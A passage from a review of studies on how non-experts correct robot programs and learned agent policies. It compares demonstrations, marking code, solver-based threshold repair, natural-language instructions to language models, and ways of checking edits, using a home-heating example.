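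Seven of the 20 participants improved on neither measure. Kim and colleagues give three causes, which overlap slightly:

- In four cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true. Participants could see that the virtual player had stopped but not which condition was responsible.
- Two participants wanted the player to run along a curve, but the programming language had no command for this.
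- In two cases, the language model deleted branches that the participant wanted to keep. One person ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short.

Despite these problems, 18 of the 20 said that correcting the program was easy.

The quality of the initial explanation seemed to matter. Ten participants' first programs scored above 80% on at least one measure. Nine of the ten had explained the purpose of their actions, and seven had described what to do if the situation turned out differently. An expert could learn to do both without learning to program, though the study didn't test whether this training helps.

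Larger programs would be harder to correct this way. Five participants already found the flowcharts difficult to follow as they grew. Kim and colleagues also had three people program a robot to fetch a box for a factory worker. All three got the behavior they wanted, but this was only a small demonstration that the method can work outside soccer.

### Do teachers know what the robot has learned?

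To correct a robot, a teacher needs to know what it can already do. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, studied this with 36 workers at a horticultural site who knew how to sort plants but had no background in robotics. Each worker taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. The robot had to learn to reach every position from demonstrations at only a few. Its model was statistical, so the workers could correct it only by giving more demonstrations.

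Sena and Howard scored teaching efficiency by dividing the share of positions the robot had learned by the number of demonstrations. For example, a robot that can handle 80 of 100 positions after four demonstrations scores 20%. The study had four groups of nine workers, and each worker taught the task three times.

| What the worker saw while teaching | Average efficiency in the third session |
|---|---|
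| No attempts by the robot | 11.4% |
| The robot repeating the latest demonstration | 11.9% |
| The robot trying plants that the worker chose | 13.7% |
| The robot trying the four corners and the center after each demonstration | 27.0% |

Workers who chose their own tests scored only slightly higher than those who saw no attempts during teaching. They knew the job well, but this didn't seem to help them find where the robot would fail. Testing the robot at five preset positions spread across the tray worked much better.

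Part of that advantage may come from the scoring. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so five attempts took about two minutes, and sessions lasted at most 15 minutes. The group with preset tests may have had time for fewer demonstrations, which would raise its efficiency if the first few demonstrations teach the robot the most.

In an earlier experiment, Sena and Howard asked 30 beginners to teach a small robot to move through a maze. A picture showed which of 140 starting points the robot could handle. Median efficiency was 13.4% with the picture and 7.6% without it. Rules about where to demonstrate next made little further difference (14%). Showing people what the robot couldn't do was apparently enough to help them choose better demonstrations.

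A successful demonstration can also give a teacher false confidence. For *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), Sun, Zhu and Howard had 20 beginners teach a robot to pick up objects. Half first practiced with a headset display that guided the path, grip angle and speed of their movements. The others practiced the same amount without guidance. Everyone then gave 30 demonstrations per task without guidance, and the researchers trained a separate neural network on each set.

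| Task | Robot's success after guided practice | Robot's success after unguided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a prism | 75% | 15% |
| Pick up a cube | 91% | 25% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |

Every demonstration had worked when the robot replayed it, so the unguided teachers had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. Simulations suggest that inconsistency caused the problem. When the researchers varied only the path of successful demonstrations, the robot's grasping success rate fell from 87.5% to 10%.

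Operators can't edit these networks like a program, but the finding matters when they correct a robot by giving more demonstrations. Software that infers landmarks needs demonstrations with the objects in different places, while this network needed ones where the hand approached the objects in a consistent way. So a teacher can know how to do the job without knowing which kind of demonstration the robot needs.

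### The cost of trying a robot program

A robot has to carry out each test physically, whereas a spreadsheet can apply a new formula to a thousand rows almost instantly. At 25 seconds per attempt, testing every plant in Sena and Howard's tray would take 42 minutes. To be fairly sure of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of situations, a teacher would need about 300 random tests, which would take more than two hours, not counting the time to rearrange the objects.

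Some tests are also dangerous. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) reports on eight people who recorded 168 demonstrations. The researchers judged about 4% unsafe because replaying them could damage the robot or the equipment, and ran each of these only once instead of the usual three or more times.

Correcting a robot in simulation avoids the danger of running a physical one and can save time. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants corrected a simulated robot because some of the methods being compared caused erratic arm movements. But a simulator that uses the exact position of every object wouldn't reproduce the failures in Alexandrova and colleagues' 12 tasks, which all came from inaccurate position estimates.

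Long tasks make repairs slower too, because the robot may have to repeat the early steps before it reaches the faulty one. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025) describes a system that runs the task up to a chosen step and then lets the person demonstrate the rest again. Fourteen of its 16 participants had never taught a robot by demonstration. One participant marked too few steps in the original demonstration, so the robot strayed too far from the intended path and had to be reset. Some participants needed more than four rounds of correction.

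Each test takes so much effort that people have good reason to stop once the task works. A computer could look for the difficult situations instead. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action Fixes* (2014), Forbes, Chung and colleagues had the robot search for arrangements in which its program would fail, then asked other people to fix the program on a screen. They tried this with 31 local workers.

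This could catch cases where the robot can't reach an object or complete a movement. But in the jug example, the robot can reach the wrong spot without difficulty. To detect that failure, the computer would need correct information about where the cup belongs, which is on the tray, and that is what it got wrong.

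## Is direct editing better than correcting by example, by instruction or by automatic repair?

Direct editing is the most precise way to change a learned program, but it requires the most from the operator, who has to find the faulty line and know what to write instead. Three other methods leave part of that work to a computer. The operator can mark parts of the program as right or wrong, give the correct action for a moment when the agent went wrong, or tell a language model what to change.

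In the heating program with the cold bedrooms, the second rule heats the house to 15 °C after three hours without movement, even when the family is asleep.

| Method | What the operator does | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | Adds "and the time is between 06:00 and 22:00" to rule 2 | Runs the new program |
| Mark parts | Marks rule 2 as wrong and the other rules as right | Searches for another program that keeps the other rules |
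| Supply an action | Enters 17 °C as the correct target for 2 a.m. on Tuesday | Adjusts the program until it gives that target |
| Give an instruction | Types "keep the bedrooms at 17 °C while we're asleep" | Rewrites the code |

Correcting by example, by instruction or by automatic repair requires less knowledge of the code than direct editing, but the computer has to fill in whatever the operator leaves out. The best method depends on the fault. If a number is slightly off, supplying a few correct actions can work better than editing by hand. If a condition is missing, someone has to write it or describe it. Instructions are the easiest correction to give, but a language model may change more than the operator asked for.

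### Marking parts of a program right or wrong

Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, compared marking parts of a program with giving examples. Their 32 participants used software that wrote short programs for tasks such as finding the most frequent word in a text. In each round, the software proposed a program that fit everything the participant had told it so far. One group could respond only with more examples, a second could only mark pieces of code that had to be removed or kept, and a third could do both.

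The table adds up the results for three tasks. The times and rounds are the lowest and highest of the three tasks' medians.

| | Examples | Marks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 71–168 | 50–61 | 54–96 |
| Rounds per task | 2–4 | 8–15 | 7.5–8 |
| Sessions ending in a correct program | 28 of 33 | 18 of 27 | 24 of 32 |
| Sessions ending in a wrong program | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct programs with no useless parts | 10 | 13 | 17 |

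Marking a piece of code was quicker than inventing an example, but marking took more rounds, so the total time didn't differ significantly. People who could do both preferred marking, and examples made up only about a third of their feedback.

Examples can't remove useless code, as the last row of the table shows. A program that reverses a list twice gives the same result as one that leaves the list alone, so no example can rule out the two reversals. Several people in the examples group tried to remove such code and failed. One complained that the software "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do". Useless code doesn't change what an agent does, but it makes the program harder for the next person to read.

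The group that could only mark code had the lowest share of correct programs. The screen showed the result of each line for every example the participant had given, so this group saw results only for the example it started with. Peleg and colleagues think it is easier to judge a program when you can see it work on several examples. So examples seem useful for testing a program even when marking code is the faster way to change it.

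All 32 participants were developers or computer science students, although only eight knew Scala, the programming language used. Nine said that seeing the intermediate results helped them with unfamiliar code. An operator who can't program might get some of the same help, but would still have to decide which piece was wrong. If the operator marks a correct piece as wrong, the software discards every program that contains it, including the right one.

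### Repairing numbers from a few corrections

An operator who can't say which line is wrong may still know what the agent should have done. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018), in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, built a repair method that needs only this kind of correction. It works on *state machines*, programs that switch a robot between behaviors such as "go to the ball" and "kick". Each switch depends on numeric thresholds, for example how close the ball must be. The repair has four steps:

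1. The robot records its sensor readings and its current behavior at every moment.
2. A person picks a moment when the behavior was wrong and enters the right one.
3. Software puts the recorded readings into the program, so that only the thresholds remain unknown.
4. A *solver*, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for the smallest changes to the thresholds that satisfy the corrections.

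In one case, a soccer robot kept driving toward the ball when it should have kicked. With the readings filled in, the rule allowed a kick only if a distance threshold was greater than 80. The threshold was exactly 80, so the solver raised it to 80.5.

The same method could adjust the heating program. Suppose the solver may change only the three-hour threshold in rule 2, in steps of half an hour. The family was last up at 22:00, and they enter two corrections for that night:

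- At 02:00, after 4 hours without movement, the target should have been 17 °C. Rule 2 must not apply yet, so the threshold has to be more than 4 hours.
- At 05:00, after 7 hours without movement, the target should also have been 17 °C. The threshold has to be more than 7 hours.

The smallest change that satisfies both corrections is to raise the threshold from 3 hours to 7.5. The bedrooms now stay warm until morning. But at 13:00 the next day, when everyone has been out for 5 hours, the program heats the empty house to 20 °C. The family enters a third correction, that the target should have been 15 °C, which requires a threshold of at most 5 hours.

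No threshold is both above 7 and at most 5, so the solver has to leave one correction unsatisfied. It chooses the repair with the lowest cost:

cost = H × (number of corrections not satisfied) + total change in the thresholds

H sets how much a missed correction matters compared with a large change. With H = 10, the main options are:

| Threshold | Corrections not satisfied | Cost |
|---|---|---|
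| 3 hours (no change) | 02:00 and 05:00 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| 4.5 hours | 05:00 | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 |
| 7.5 hours | 13:00 | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 |

The solver picks 4.5 hours, and the bedrooms now turn cold at 02:30 instead of 01:00. This is a poor repair, because the rule needs to treat night and day differently. The direct edit did that by adding a condition about the time, but the solver can change only numbers already in the rule. Holtz and colleagues assume that the program's structure is right. Still, the conflict is useful, since corrections that no threshold can satisfy suggest that a condition is missing.

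Automatic repair works very well when the program's structure is right. Holtz and colleagues gave an expert 30 minutes to adjust the thresholds of three robot programs by hand, with full access to the code and a simulator. They then repaired the original programs automatically, using two or three corrections for each.

| Robot's task | Success before | After the expert's changes | After solver repair |
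|---|---|---|---|
| Get the ball and shoot | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Redirect a pass with one touch | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Park at a charging station | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On a real soccer robot, five corrections in two rounds raised the success rate from about 25% to about 85%. A more elaborate program that the team had tuned for a competition succeeded about 75% of the time on the same tests.

This result is the strongest evidence against editing by hand, because the expert could read all the code and still did worse than the solver. The thresholds affect one another, and the shooting program has 12, which are hard to balance by trial and error. But only one expert took part, and half an hour is a short time for this task.

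The choice of corrections also matters. When Holtz and colleagues drew corrections at random from a set of 40, a single informative one could improve the robot's performance dramatically, while others did almost nothing. The average success rate took 23 corrections to reach its peak of 87%. An operator who doesn't know which moments are informative might therefore need many more than two corrections.

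Entering a correction takes some technical skill too. The method is meant for roboticists who read the robot's log. According to a later paper, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020), the user can mark a late switch in the log, but if the robot switched when it shouldn't have, the user has to simulate what would have happened otherwise. A soccer coach could easily see that a robot kicked too early, but would need a simpler way to enter the correction.

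### Teaching a driving program with words and demonstrations

A language model can add the missing condition that a solver can't. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) combined instructions with demonstrations so that people with little technical background could teach an agent to drive in a racing game. The language model turns instructions such as "never leave the road" into a program with adjustable numbers, and the demonstrations determine those numbers. For example, the program might steer according to the car's position on the road and the direction of the track ahead, while the demonstrations set how strongly each affects the steering.

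After each training run, the user can watch the agent drive and read an English summary of its strategy. They can then add or remove instructions and demonstrations. One participant read that the agent slowed down for sharp corners, which the summary described as "border=1". They then asked for full speed where "border<0.4", and the language model put that condition into the code. So people can learn from a readable summary how to word a precise correction, even if they never see the program.

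Of the 34 participants, 29 had little or no experience developing AI. Half used InterPReT, while the others gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could test the agent from any starting position and train it as often as they liked.

On the track they had practiced on, the two groups' agents drove about equally fast (average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6), but the InterPReT group used 44% less demonstration data. Their agents also did better in less familiar conditions:

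| Test | InterPReT's lead in average speed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Same track, awkward starting positions | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Same track, random disturbances to the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

Participants found the two systems equally easy to use. The InterPReT group's agents drove better on new tracks than the other group's, but the InterPReT group didn't expect significantly better driving there than the other group did.

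The two groups differed both in whether they gave instructions and in the kind of policy they trained. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the InterPReT group's data to train two other versions. One was a program the language model wrote without instructions, and the other was a neural network that received inputs based on the instructions. Both did worse than InterPReT, which suggests the instructions and the program each helped. However, the data came from people who had been responding to InterPReT's mistakes, so the data may have suited InterPReT best.

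Driving is also a favorable task because the participants and the language model both started with a lot of knowledge about it. The model used that knowledge to fill in whatever the instructions left out, and it would have less of it for an unusual machine that only a few people operate.

With InterPReT, operators also can't use instructions to remove a bad habit they have demonstrated themselves. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the program learns to treat that slow speed as fast, and they can't tell it to go faster than they did.

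### Directing code changes in words

Many people without programming experience now build whole applications by telling a language model what they want, a practice called *vibe coding*. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) describes it as programming while reading and writing little or no code. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a woman with a background in educational management and no software experience specified an app in Romanian, tested it and had its bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with the app she needed.

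One success doesn't show how often others manage this. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed informal sources and counted 132 reported experiences, of which 64% were about quick success, 13% about rewriting requests again and again, and 11% about giving up. People may be more likely to write about their successes. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers and professionals reported abandoning messy or buggy code about equally often, but professionals may attempt harder projects, so this doesn't mean the two groups are equally good at it. Skill does seem to matter, since *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) found that both abilities predict how well people do.

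Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, compared instructions with direct editing more closely. Their 18 participants, mostly data journalists, had to create programs that reproduced published maps. Half were experienced programmers in the language used, and the other half were near-novices, though many of these were expert mapmakers. Everyone tried three tools: one for changing the program through menus and sliders, GitHub Copilot with the language model GPT-5, and one that combined menus and sliders with written requests.

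| | Menus and sliders | Written requests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished the map | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Median time | 5 min 17 s | Over 30 min | 7 min 11 s |
| Reported workload, from 0 to 20 | 4.3 | 10.0 | 4.9 |

When people had both options, they made only 6% of their edits with written requests, mostly to avoid repetitive work.

Written requests often undid earlier progress. One participant had a map in which larger power plants had larger symbols, and asked Copilot to color the symbols by category. Copilot added the colors but removed the size differences. More than half of the participants at some point received code that displayed nothing. Near-novices couldn't find the error themselves, so they could do little more than report that the code didn't work.

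The menus prevented this because they allowed only changes that produced a working map. They also reminded people what they could change, and people could check them to see what the language model had edited. One participant asked for intervals of 0.25 and noticed at once that the model had chosen a different way of dividing the data.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers' tool was built for maps, while Copilot is a general tool whose code participants had to copy into another program. But operators could have a similar advantage when editing a learned policy written in a small domain-specific language, because a menu can list everything the language allows. The tree editor for the cooking game Overcooked worked this way, although its usability ratings varied widely. So operators can edit a program directly without typing code, and these results favor menus for single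 changes and a language model for repetitive ones.

### When people's corrections make things worse

The map experiment gave people a picture of the result they were supposed to reach, but operators often have to decide for themselves whether anything needs correcting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans.

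The ranges in the table cover two groups, because some people could also step in while the agent was working.

| Task | Original plan | Quality out of 5, original → edited | Correct results, no editing → editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.9 | 72–78% → 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% → 36–52% |
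| Set alarms | Sound | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% → 75–82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% → 90–92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% → 3–22% |

Editing significantly increased correct results only for the currency plan. It made all three sound plans and the TV repair plan worse, but the only significant drop in correct results was for the alarms plan.

The currency plan failed because one step contained two transactions, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Splitting the step in two would have fixed it. The tutorial had explained this, but most people with editing tools didn't fix the plan. Among people who couldn't edit, 80–89% trusted the plan, even though it never worked.

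People did better when they could correct the agent's actions as it worked. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people step in raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% when they couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% when they could. Across all tasks, they specified the right action themselves 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times. It is probably easier to see that an itinerary misses Mount Fuji than to predict how an agent will interpret a step in a plan.

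Current models would write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. But that could make editing less useful, because a larger share of people's edits would change plans that needed no correction. He et al. suggest running the agent in simulation first, so that people can see the results before deciding whether to change the plan.

### Checking what a change did

Whichever method the operator uses, someone needs to check the new program. The computer can replay past situations, list the situations in which the old and new programs behave differently, or prove that the new program has some property. For the first two, the operator only has to recognize good behavior in particular cases, while a proof requires them to state correctly, in advance, what they want.

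Replaying last winter's records through the edited heating program would show warmer bedrooms at night. If the family never went away that winter, the replay wouldn't show the heat that the edit wastes on an empty house. Replay is also less reliable for most other agents. The heating controller doesn't affect the clock or the motion sensor, but if a new Pong program moves the paddle differently, the rest of the recorded game no longer applies, and the operator needs a simulator.

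In *Supporting end-user debugging of trigger-action rules for IoT applications*, a tool that simulates situations and detects conflicting rules helped users find and correct mistakes more accurately. But people don't always use such tools. Participants in the smart-home study by Zhang and colleagues rarely looked at the replay of past events.

A list of differences gives the operator less to look at. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, designed displays of this kind for smart-home rules. For a small program, a computer can work the list out from the code, without any records. These are the differences for the two heating repairs, when the windows are shut:

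| Repair | Where the new program differs | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the time of day | At night, after 3 hours or more without movement | 15 °C | 17 °C |
| Raise the threshold to 7.5 hours | At night, after 3 to 7.5 hours without movement | 15 °C | 17 °C |
| | By day, after 3 to 7.5 hours without movement | 15 °C | 20 °C |

The last row shows the problem with the threshold repair before anyone leaves the house. The first row is less helpful, because "without movement" covers both a sleeping family and an absent one, and the operator has to think of the absent one. A list of differences also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. An edit near the top of a large tree could produce a very long list, unless the software groups similar cases, as ColDeco does with spreadsheet rows.

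A proof covers every possible situation. The family could require that after 24 hours without movement, the target is never above 15 °C. The edited program would fail this check because it still heats to 17 °C at night, so the family would learn about the waste before their next holiday. But if they wrote "3 hours" instead of "24", the checker would reject any program that kept them warm while they slept. The temporal logic experiments showed that people often misjudge what such statements mean.

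In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) tried to make it easier for people who build web applications with a language model to state requirements. The user clicks on parts of the application to specify, for example, that pressing "Apply" must change the total price. Software then checks the code for a path from the button to the total. This would catch a discount button that displays "Discount applied!" but leaves the price unchanged. The checker found all 30 violations the researchers planted and raised no false alarms, while the best language model found 26. These figures measure how well the checker works once it has the right requirements, not how well users can state them.

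The checker also cannot verify some requirements. Before building it, Vir and colleagues had three AI systems create and then modify four applications, and counted 23 different failures. The checker's language could fully express only 11 of them. The language cannot express anything that depends on running the application, such as whether an outside service returns the right value.

One failure was in an application for scheduling speakers. Each speaker could have only one time slot. A later request allowed several speakers to share a slot, and all three systems dropped the original rule when they made the change. The schedule still appeared to work, so the user had no obvious reason to test the rule again. If the user had stated the rule as a requirement, the software could have checked it after every change.
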